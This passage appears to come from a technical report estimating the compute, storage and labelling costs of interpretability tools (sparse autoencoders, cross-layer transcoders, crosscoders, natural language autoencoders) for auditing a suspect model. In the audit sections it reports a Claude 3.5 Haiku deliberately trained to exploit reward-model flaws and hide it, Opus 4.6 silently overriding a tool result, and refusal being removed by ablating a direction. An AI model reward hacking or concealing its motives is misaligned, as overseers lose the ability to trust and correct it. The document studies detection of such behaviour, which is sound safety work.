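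Draye and colleagues found that sparse kernels are slower than ordinary ones when too many features are active. The break-even point was about 20 active features for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the activations, and about 100 for one 32 times as wide. Far more features are active early in training than at the end. In the Llama run, the number fell below 100 only after about a third of training, so the library starts with ordinary kernels and switches to sparse ones automatically.

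JumpReLU also complicates the use of sparse kernels. The method that trains its thresholds adjusts some inactive features, and a sparse kernel would skip those adjustments. Ameisen and colleagues thought skipping them might not matter, but had not tried it.

Instead of thresholds, Zhuo and colleagues use Cross-Layer TopK, which ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps a fixed number of the strongest, in their case 360. The CLT can then use more features in layers where reconstruction is hard. It used about 14 per token in the middle layers and fewer than one in the last layer. Because the number of active features is fixed, the team does not have to search for the right penalty, and sparse kernels are easier to use.

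They also changed how the GPUs share the work. Each GPU still holds the reading weights of some features, but it now computes one slice of the reconstruction using all the active features. The GPUs exchange only a short list of active features for each token and no longer add up full reconstructions. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement but had not built it.

These changes cut the arithmetic per step by a factor of about 56, based on the paper's operation counts, but made the step only 2.9 times as fast. Dividing the work differently made it 1.9 times as fast even with ordinary multiplication, and skipping inactive features contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6. Most of the time must therefore have gone into moving data within and between GPUs. For the same reason, I would not rely on the estimate of 12,000 GPU-hours calculated above for the example CLT.

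Cross-Layer TopK also had fewer dead features (3.2%, compared with 41.2% for JumpReLU), so a Cross-Layer TopK dictionary about 40% smaller would contain as many live features. The comparison may overstate this advantage, because JumpReLU was sensitive to its penalty setting and more tuning could have improved it.

### Splitting the dictionary

Mudide and colleagues worked on the encoder's forward pass, the step that sparse kernels cannot speed up. Their Switch SAE consists of many small SAEs and a router, a tiny network that sends each activation to one of them. It is based on the mixture-of-experts design, which Kimi K2 also uses.

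A Switch SAE made of 128 small SAEs used up to 128 times fewer operations per activation than an ordinary SAE with the same total number of features. It reconstructed activations slightly less well than an SAE that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, but better than the older type with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. At equal reconstruction error, the Switch SAE often needed about a tenth of the compute.

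A Switch SAE has the disadvantage of needing more features, and so more memory. Two of its small SAEs may have to learn the same feature if the router sends activations containing it to each of them. Near-exact copies made up about 5 to 10% of the features.

A tenfold saving would cut the compute needed to train the 16-million-feature SAE on the example model from 31,000 GPU-hours to about 3,000. But Mudide and colleagues tested the method on much smaller models. They ran most of their tests on GPT-2 small, whose activations have only 768 numbers, and the rest on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The method also worked less well on MLP outputs than on the residual stream, so the saving may not extend to transcoders and CLTs, which reconstruct MLP outputs.

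### Using fewer bits per number

Storing numbers at lower precision can also reduce the memory and time needed for training. chanind-goodfire compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Storing weights in 2 bytes and Adam's running averages in 1 byte reduced memory use from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB for an SAE with 262,144 features and made training 1.41 times as fast. At lower precision, and with some intermediate results recomputed instead of stored, an SAE with 1,048,576 features fit on a single H100, but it did not fit at full precision.

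On a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, the lower-precision SAEs did about as well as the full-precision ones. But in a second test, the SAEs with 1-byte averages reconstructed the activations of a text's first token about 23 times worse than the full-precision SAEs did. These activations are unusually large, and the training data had left them out. Stochastic rounding rounds each number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so that many tiny adjustments do not all round to zero. It reduced the gap to a factor of about two, with no extra memory and 1.6% more time.

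This failure affected large activations, not unfamiliar ones in general. All the combinations came close to full precision on another held-out group of tokens, whose activations were smaller than usual. A team looking for an unusual behaviour should therefore check the size of the activations in its suspect transcripts before relying on a low-precision dictionary.

Low precision also interfered with learned thresholds like those in JumpReLU. With otherwise identical settings, the full-precision SAE ended with 17 active features per token, compared with 70 for the one with 1-byte averages. Keeping only the thresholds in full precision largely fixed this in a shorter test, though that test was run only once.

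If the same recipe worked for the example CLT, each parameter and its averages would take 4 bytes instead of 12. The CLT would then fit on about 350 GPUs, and the developer with 500 to spare could train it. This estimate extrapolates from single-layer SAEs, whose quality chanind-goodfire measured only up to about half a million features.

The recorded activations can be compressed in a similar way. Draye and colleagues stored them as 1-byte numbers and compressed the files further, which reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6. At that ratio, the 28 PB of MLP inputs and outputs for the example model would shrink to about 8 PB. But the rounding alone introduced an error of 12.5%, about as large as the reconstruction error of Anthropic's CLT for its 18-layer model. A team that needs an accurate dictionary may prefer to buy more storage instead.

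### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

A CLT can start from trained weights instead of random ones. Google DeepMind built its multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones it had already trained for the same model. Simply joining these produced many duplicate features, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. The team therefore went through the layers in order and, each time it chose a feature, excluded the most similar features in later layers. It then began training with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number over 50,000 steps.

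For the example model, this suggests training the ordinary transcoders first. By the formula, they would take about 6% as much compute as the CLT, and the investigators could start using them while the CLT was still training. The technical paper describes the method as a response to the large amount of compute that multi-layer training requires, but it does not report how much compute the better starting point saved.

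## Ways to avoid training everything anew

The estimates so far assume that the team starts with only the suspect model. A developer that already has a dictionary for an earlier snapshot can update that dictionary with much less time and compute. A developer without one can study a single layer, or train a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English and needs no dictionary.

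### Reusing an earlier dictionary

Two snapshots of one model are more alike than two separately trained models, because the later snapshot is trained from the earlier one's weights. Many features may therefore keep the same directions.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs can be reused between base models, which have had only pretraining, and the chat models finetuned from them. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model, swapped the SAEs, and measured how much the reconstructions harmed each model's predictions. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, where finetuning had changed the weights unusually much. It also failed on a small group of very large activations, mostly near the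 start of a text.

Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million activations from the chat model fixed the second problem. The updated SAE was about as accurate as a new one trained on 800 million tokens, 160 times as many, but Kissane and colleagues did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret. At that ratio, updating a 16-million-feature SAE for the example model would take about 200 GPU-hours instead of 31,000. Updating the smaller CLT would take 2,300 GPU-hours instead of 370,000, but the team would still need more than 1,000 GPUs to hold it. There is much less evidence that this works for CLTs, which Google DeepMind updated this way only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models.

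In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. They trained SAEs on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the text. A developer could avoid part of it by including agent transcripts when it first trains the SAE.

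In one study, later training often changed when a feature was active, so its old label may no longer fit. The researchers used one SAE on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and picked the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in each version. Only five features were on both lists. The chat model's 64 features could reconstruct only about a quarter of the direction that controls refusal (by squared length). Removing this partial reconstruction from the chat model's activations still reduced the share of harmful requests that got a safe response from nearly all to about 10%.

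These experiments compare base models with chat models. Long reinforcement learning on agent tasks could change the weights more, as finetuning did in Gemma v1. The developer can check this by running the old dictionary on the new snapshot. Five million tokens would take about six minutes at Goodfire's recording speed, and the reconstruction error on different kinds of text would show where the dictionary needs more training.

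Developers could also improve an SAE with a short final stage of training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) used the last 25 million training tokens to also teach the SAE to preserve the model's predictions, which removed 20 to 50% of the harm that its reconstructions did to those predictions. A developer who already has an SAE for a smaller model could transfer it to the larger one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* reports that this can halve the compute needed to train an SAE on the larger model.

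### Finding what later training added

Because rare features barely affect the average, a low reconstruction error does not show that a reused dictionary contains the features that matter.

For example, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an automated investigator could uncover this with an SAE whose training text included the documents that had taught the model about the flaws. It failed with an SAE trained on other text. In their own experiment, an SAE trained on generic text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model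 bias that connected them. That SAE had at least been trained on the model under investigation, whereas one reused from before the extra training would have been trained without either the documents or the changed weights.

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, and researchers use it to find such differences. This is one form of model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. The team runs the same text through the old and new snapshots and records both activations for each token, $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$. Each feature has one activity, computed from both, but a separate direction for each snapshot:

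$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{\text{old}}\, x_{\text{old}} + W^{enc}_{\text{new}}\, x_{\text{new}} + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{dec}_c f + b_c$$

Here $c$ stands for either snapshot. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties of both. After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions show where the model uses it:

$$r_i = \frac{\|W^{dec}_{\text{new},i}\|}{\|W^{dec}_{\text{old},i}\| + \|W^{dec}_{\text{new},i}\|}$$

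A value near 0.5 means both snapshots use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests the feature is new. The team can then start with the features near 1 instead of going through millions.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained crosscoders on two or three pretraining snapshots at a time. The crosscoders had 16,384 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, using activations from the middle layer of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. Replacing the original activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions mostly raised the models' prediction loss by less than 0.2. For the example model, a one-layer crosscoder with a million features would take about 290 GPU-hours for 3 billion tokens, twice as many as an SAE, and 86 TB of storage for uncompressed activations.

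Some apparently new features are artefacts. The sparsity penalty grows with the length of both directions, so training may shrink the older model's direction to zero even when that model weakly represents the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) address such errors in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A team that finds a suspicious new feature should check directly whether the older model has it.

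In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared two models' computations, rather than their representations as a crosscoder does. They built a hybrid from the MLP blocks of a base model and the other parts of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from it. At each of the 28 layers, they then trained a small transcoder to supply what the base model's MLP block lacked compared with the reasoning model's.

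With these adapters, the hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens, down from 28.5% without them. The adapters needed 380 million training tokens and only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer, compared with 20 to 200 in typical transcoders. Hu and colleagues traced the model's tendency to write words like "wait" to 2.4% of the adapter features. Removing those features shortened its answers by more than half.

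For the example model, the same recipe would take about 40 GPU-hours at half peak speed if training compared only the final predictions and the activations. Hu and colleagues also passed the activations from each layer of one model through the remaining layers of the other. Doing this at all 61 layers would raise the total to about 1,700 GPU-hours, much less than the 23,000 for a full set of transcoders.

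The adapters leave out any change to attention. The reasoning model was also trained on another model's written reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning of its own. In a mixture-of-experts model, later training could send tokens to different experts, which might make the difference too large for a small adapter to capture.

### Studying one layer

An SAE with a million features on one middle layer of the example model takes only 145 GPU-hours, but it shows only what the model represents at that point. In the Dallas example, it would probably show an active Texas feature before the model answered "Austin". Finding out which earlier features activated that one, or how the later layers turned it into "Austin", requires transcoders on the other layers.

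Using only one layer can also miss information that appears at another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool described in the next subsection to read the misaligned version of Haiku at two depths. They found references to reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, but only the individual habits two thirds of the way through.

Training SAEs on a few layers at different depths would reduce this risk. Google DeepMind trained its largest SAEs at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model. Training four SAEs with a million features each would take 580 GPU-hours on the example model, and the recorded activations would fill 172 TB. Google DeepMind also trained crosscoders on the four layers together, so that one feature can represent a concept that persists across layers. Both methods would still miss the steps in the layers between.

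### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA produces a short English text, called an explanation, for a single activation. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and each training step works as follows:

1. The team takes an activation $h$ from one layer of the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and scales it to length 1.
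2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the explanation, without seeing $h$, and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error.

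The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement learning because its output is a series of separate word choices, and ordinary training cannot pass an error signal back through them. The team measures reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

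This objective does not require readable text, and an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer close to its starting style. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the two copies do not seem to rely on a code hidden in the wording.

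#### Cost of training and reading

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The example model uses slightly more parameters per token, so the same recipe would take about 700 GPU-hours if it ran as efficiently. That is about five times as many GPU-hours as a one-layer SAE with a million features would need, but far fewer than a CLT would.

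Memory is the bigger obstacle. At 12 bytes per parameter, as in the CLT estimate, a full verbalizer and a reconstructor with two thirds of the layers would need about 21 TB, the combined memory of 260 H100s. This excludes the original model and the copy used for the style penalty. The team would also need working software for reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, which a frontier developer would have but most outside auditors would not.

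A team short on time could stop training early. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tested whether the explanations revealed things an auditor would want to know. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. Some then declined even as the reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because details that help an auditor do not always help the reconstructor.

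Once the NLA exists, a researcher can read its first explanations within minutes, without labelling features or tracing a graph. But explaining every token of a 50,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per activation, would produce 25 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and had a language model grade the explanations of their activations. In one test, this method detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, because the sample often missed the few sentences that expressed it. Bazzani and Mossing averaged neighbouring activations so that one explanation would cover a longer stretch of text. This helped detect fabrications that ran over many tokens,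 but it blurred information that appeared at only one position.

#### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the statements, depending on the NLA. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

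Those percentages probably overstate the problem for an auditor, because an explanation that correctly reported a thought the model never wrote down would also count as unsupported. The explanations also carried a lot of information, since a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be both informative and false, because training rewards text that helps reconstruct the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the description is correct. For a passage about Korean historical records, Anthropic's NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name was wrong, but it could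 still help the reconstructor produce the right kind of activation.

More training may not make an NLA's explanations more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, the rate rose as the reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing made explanations substantially more accurate by adding 50 rounds in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague.

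Checking an NLA explanation against the text cannot show whether its claims about the model's reasoning are true. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur in the explanations over several tokens and confirm them by other methods. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph then showed that the model drew on both numbers, and more strongly on its own. The NLA supplied the hypothesis quickly, but the team still needed the slower attribution graph to see how the model had chosen between the two numbers.

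NLAs had one clear advantage over SAEs in the audit of the misaligned version of Haiku. Without access to the training data that had caused the model's hidden motive, an automated investigator found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with under 3% with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Like the SAE, the NLA had learned only from generic text, but its two copies started from the misaligned model's weights, so they already contained what that model knew about reward-model bias. Most attempts still failed, so failing to find a hidden motive with an NLA would give little reassurance that none exists.

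### What to keep ready

Each shortcut requires something the developer saved or built before the pause. The times below are estimates for the example model and exclude recording.

| Approach | Keep ready | Training left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Update an SAE | A 16-million-feature SAE for an earlier snapshot, with its code and settings | 200 GPU-hours |
| One-layer crosscoder | An earlier snapshot and a text collection to run through both models | 290 GPU-hours |
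| Transcoder adapters | An earlier snapshot and code for training through the whole model | 40 to 1,700 GPU-hours |
| New one-layer SAE | Recording software, tested settings and a chosen layer | 145 GPU-hours |
| NLA | Summaries for the first stage and a tested reinforcement learning setup | 700 GPU-hours, plus the first stage |

An NLA from an earlier snapshot could shorten the last of these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their NLAs from snapshots taken before or early in reinforcement learning. They report good transfer to other versions of the model, though they did not study this carefully. For a suspect model, retraining from its own weights would be safer, since an older NLA may lack the kind of knowledge that the Haiku audit depended on.

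Old snapshots need little storage. At 2 bytes per parameter, one snapshot of the example model takes up about 2 TB, compared with 14 PB for a full recording of its activations. The developer should keep several from different stages of training. If the older snapshot in a comparison already had the suspect behaviour, a crosscoder would class the behaviour's features as shared, and the comparison would miss them. Giving each saved snapshot the test that first detected the behaviour would show which one to compare with.

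## Labelling features and testing the labels

Training produces millions of numbered features but doesn't show what any of them means. By the estimates below, language models could label all 30 million features of a large dictionary for under a million dollars. Making sure a label is right takes several hundred times as much work per feature as writing it.

### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source system that labels features in three steps:

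1. Run the dictionary over a sample of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and note where each feature is active.
2. Choose 40 short passages in which the feature is active, mark the active tokens and add the strength of each activation.
3. Give the passages to a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask what they have in common.

Some features are easier to understand from the tokens they promote than from the tokens they are active on. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, $W_U W^{dec}_i$, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a high score means that the feature makes that token more likely. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind the system, gave the example of a feature in a small model that was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation. The labelling model found no pattern in these, but corrected its answer when it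 was given the tokens the feature promoted most, which were "her", "she" and "herself".

Features in the middle layers are often the most abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the other features connected to them. The researchers sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. EleutherAI found human and automated labels about equally good, but its comparison used one person and 35 features, and its tests measured only how well a label predicts where the feature is active.

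The text sample has to be large enough, and similar enough to the dictionary's training data, to activate most of the features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in Paulo and colleagues' sample, but only 1% were never active in text closer to the training data. A CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token, like the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would average about 78 activations per feature in 10 million tokens, and many features would have none. The team should therefore label from a much larger sample that includes the suspect transcripts.

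Each passage was only 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expect their system to poorly describe features that depend on longer contexts. This could be a serious limitation for agent transcripts, where a feature for "this task is a test" might depend on something thousands of tokens earlier.

### Predicting where the feature is active

A good label lets a reader predict where the feature will be active in new text. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of passages with the feature active that fit the label. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

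Language models can do this test too. In *detection*, a model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out those where it expects the feature to be active. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are correct. In *simulation*, an older method, the model predicts the activation at every token, which costs at least five times as much. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings. Its rank correlation with them was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

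Scores from these tests can look better than they are, because the test passages contain the feature far more often than ordinary text does. Let $q$ be the share of passages in which the feature is active, $r$ the label's recall, and $s$ the share of the remaining passages that also fit the label. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rq}{rq + s(1-q)}$$

With $r = 0.95$, $s = 0.05$ and equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and inactive, precision is 95%. But Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passages. At $q = 0.0001$, precision falls to 0.2%, so the feature is inactive in about 99.8% of the passages that fit its label. If investigators had labelled such a feature "deception", they could infer almost nothing from its inactivity on a transcript about whether the model was being deceptive.

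Harder counterexamples expose labels that are too broad. EleutherAI had a model write new passages to fit each label, but for a significant fraction of labels the passages did not activate the feature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried to prevent overly broad labels by giving the labelling model ten documents without the feature alongside ten with it.

### Raising or suppressing one feature

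A feature's activity can correlate with a concept without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing the feature, as in the Texas experiment.

Paulo and colleagues turned this into a score. Let $z$ be the label, $\mathcal{G}(x)$ the model's normal continuations of a prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{G}_I(x)$ its continuations with the feature changed:

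$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)} \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}(x)} \log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a second language model assigns to the label after reading the text. The score is high if the label is much easier to guess from the altered text. Researchers should compare features only at equal strength, because a strong enough change makes any model produce repetitive text that is easy to describe. Strength is measured by how far the change shifts the next-token probabilities.

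One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among the features tested at that layer, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher steering scores. Discarding every feature with a poor text-based score would therefore remove some of the features that most directly affect the output.

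Steering a CLT feature is more complicated because the feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of the feature's activity instead of setting it to zero, tried several ranges of layers, and kept the range with the largest effect. Searching for the strongest range is a fair way to find out whether a feature has any influence, but it also makes a positive result more likely. A team testing a suspicion should therefore fix the range beforehand or run the same search on randomly chosen features.

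### The cost of labelling 30 million features

EleutherAI's 2024 prices are now mainly of historical interest. Labelling a million features cost $160 with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model at the time, and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing all the labels on five passages each added $125 with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Five passages are too few to judge a single label. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200, while testing the labels with fuzzing and detection on 100 passages each would cost about $12,600, over 60 times as much. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a smaller gap for 540 features, with $5 spent on labelling and $45 on scoring.

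*Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the general formula for the cost of one label:

$$\text{cost} = P_{\text{in}}\,(T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{feature}}) + P_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per input and output token, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the length of the instructions, $T_{\text{feature}}$ is the length of the passages and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the answer. The choice of model affects the cost most. Labelling the same GPT-2 dictionary would have cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o.

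*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives the most useful recent figures, which are for CLT features. To label each feature, GPT-5.2 uses about 4,000 input tokens, including 40 passages, and about 200 output tokens. The smaller GPT-5 mini then tests the label, using 22,650 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. At OpenAI's standard prices in early 2026, the two steps together cost 2.35 cents per feature.

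| Source of the price | Work included | Per million features | 30 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Label and five test passages, GPT-4o mini | $285 | $8,600 |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | The same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5,940 | $178,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Label and two tests of 100 passages, Llama 3.1 70B | $12,800 | $385,000 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, 2026 | Label by GPT-5.2, tests by GPT-5 mini | $23,500 | $705,000 |

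The price rose largely because of better models and more testing. At the 2026 rate, 30 million features would take about 800 billion input tokens and 126 billion output tokens.

A developer would probably run this work on its own hardware rather than send data from an unreleased model to another company. EleutherAI measured 7.4 seconds per feature for labelling and a five-passage test, using a compressed Llama 3 70B on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. At that speed, 30 million features would take 62,000 GPU-hours, or two and a half days on 1,000 of these GPUs. The fuller procedure would take longer. If the labelling model were as large as the example model and read at the speed of Goodfire's recording run, reading 800 billion tokens would take over five days on 1,000 GPUs. Generating the output would take additional time. Using a smaller model would shorten the process, as would reusing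 the computation for instructions that are the same for every feature.

Steering every feature is also feasible, but only for a large developer. With 100 continuations of 200 tokens per feature, the example model would generate 600 billion tokens. This would take at least 22,000 GPU-hours, and probably several times more, because generation uses GPUs inefficiently.

People cannot check all 30 million labels. At ten minutes per label, which is my assumption, one person could check 240 in a 40-hour week and would need about 2,400 years to check them all. But checking 240 labels chosen at random would show what proportion of the automated labels is wrong, to within about six percentage points.

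#### Labelling fewer features

A team studying particular prompts doesn't need all 30 million labels. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports an average of 4,188 feature activations per prompt in Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 in Gemma 2 2B. Labelling and testing all of them would cost around $100 per prompt. Labelling and testing only the 100 with the most influence on the output would cost at most $2.35 per prompt, or $470 for two hundred prompts.

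The team could also label only the features that reappear when it trains a second dictionary from a different random start. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on a model that predicts protein structures. Judging all 2,048 features would have cost about $420, compared with $43 for those that passed the filter, though the filter also removed some interpretable features. For the example CLT, training a second dictionary would take another 370,000 GPU-hours, far more than the filter would save on labelling.

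*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a label from the feature's direction instead of from passages. This could help label rare features that activate on few passages, but the labels would need the same tests.

### Why labels go wrong

Many labels describe only a feature's strongest activations. EleutherAI found that weaker activations tended to fit the label less well. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on the passages that activated a feature most strongly with labels based on passages from the full range of activation strengths. Labels based on the strongest activations were precise but missed many weak ones. Labels based on the full range covered more of the weak activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A label can fit badly even when the feature matters to the model's answer. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" was more active on the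 word "synergy".

Another problem is feature splitting, where the dictionary divides one concept among many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the CLT grew. The label "makes the model say 'during'" would be true of each of these features but would not show that suppressing one leaves the others in place.

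Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. Once the dictionary has specific features for New York and Los Angeles, the feature for American cities may stop being active on those two. The passages that activate it most strongly would still suggest the label "American cities" but wouldn't show the exceptions. In an investigation, a general feature for deception could be inactive on the kind of deception the team is looking for because a narrower feature had absorbed it, and the team would then have to find the narrower feature.

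#### Mislabelled addition features

Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels against every possible input, which is rarely feasible. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.

One feature was active when one number in a sum ended in 6 and the other in 9. From text examples alone, the researchers had thought it was active whenever a sum ended in 5, judging by what came next in the passages. Adding 6 and 9 always gives a final digit of 5, and the feature directly promotes answers ending in 5, so looking at its promoted tokens would have supported the wrong label. Distinguishing the two labels requires a sum such as 42 + 33, which ends in 5 although its numbers don't end in 6 and 9.

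The difference matters because the two kinds of feature do different jobs. Before the final threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore can't detect "sums to 5" in a single step. It needs intermediate features that act like entries in a lookup table. The 6-and-9 feature is one of these, but the wrong label described it as the result.

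The researchers also mixed up features that represent rough sizes at different levels of precision. Sometimes they could not tell whether a feature was limited to certain inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the dataset. They found these errors only because addition has a complete list of cases. No such list exists for refusing a request or hiding a motive, and Ameisen and colleagues expect dozens of refusal features to be much harder to tell apart. I see no reason to expect labels for deception to be more accurate than labels for addition.

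### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Labelling would be simpler if the team could label the model's own neurons and skip the dictionary. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) weakens the case for transcoders, a type of dictionary. It examined 13 open transcoders on models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features closely matched a single neuron.

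In these models, neuron $i$ computes

$$a_i = \sigma(W^{(i)}_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(W^{(i)}_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

and adds $a_i$ times its own output direction to the result. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Since $a_i$ can be positive or negative, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading weights and its direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron, where 1 means identical directions.

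Neuron features made up 4 to 31% of the dictionary in the second half of the layers. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 14 to 59% of all activations there. With a looser threshold of 0.6, and only at a layer two thirds of the way through, the range was 38 to 83%.

The remaining features seem less informative about the model, judging by two tests on Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the transcoder matched the MLP block's response to small changes in its input. The neuron features alone matched it as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the others reached only 0.05. They also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. When each transcoder had a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in that layer.

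The second result depends on how the transcoder was trained. With JumpReLU, a dictionary of 262,000 features had 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, and the paper does not explain the rest.

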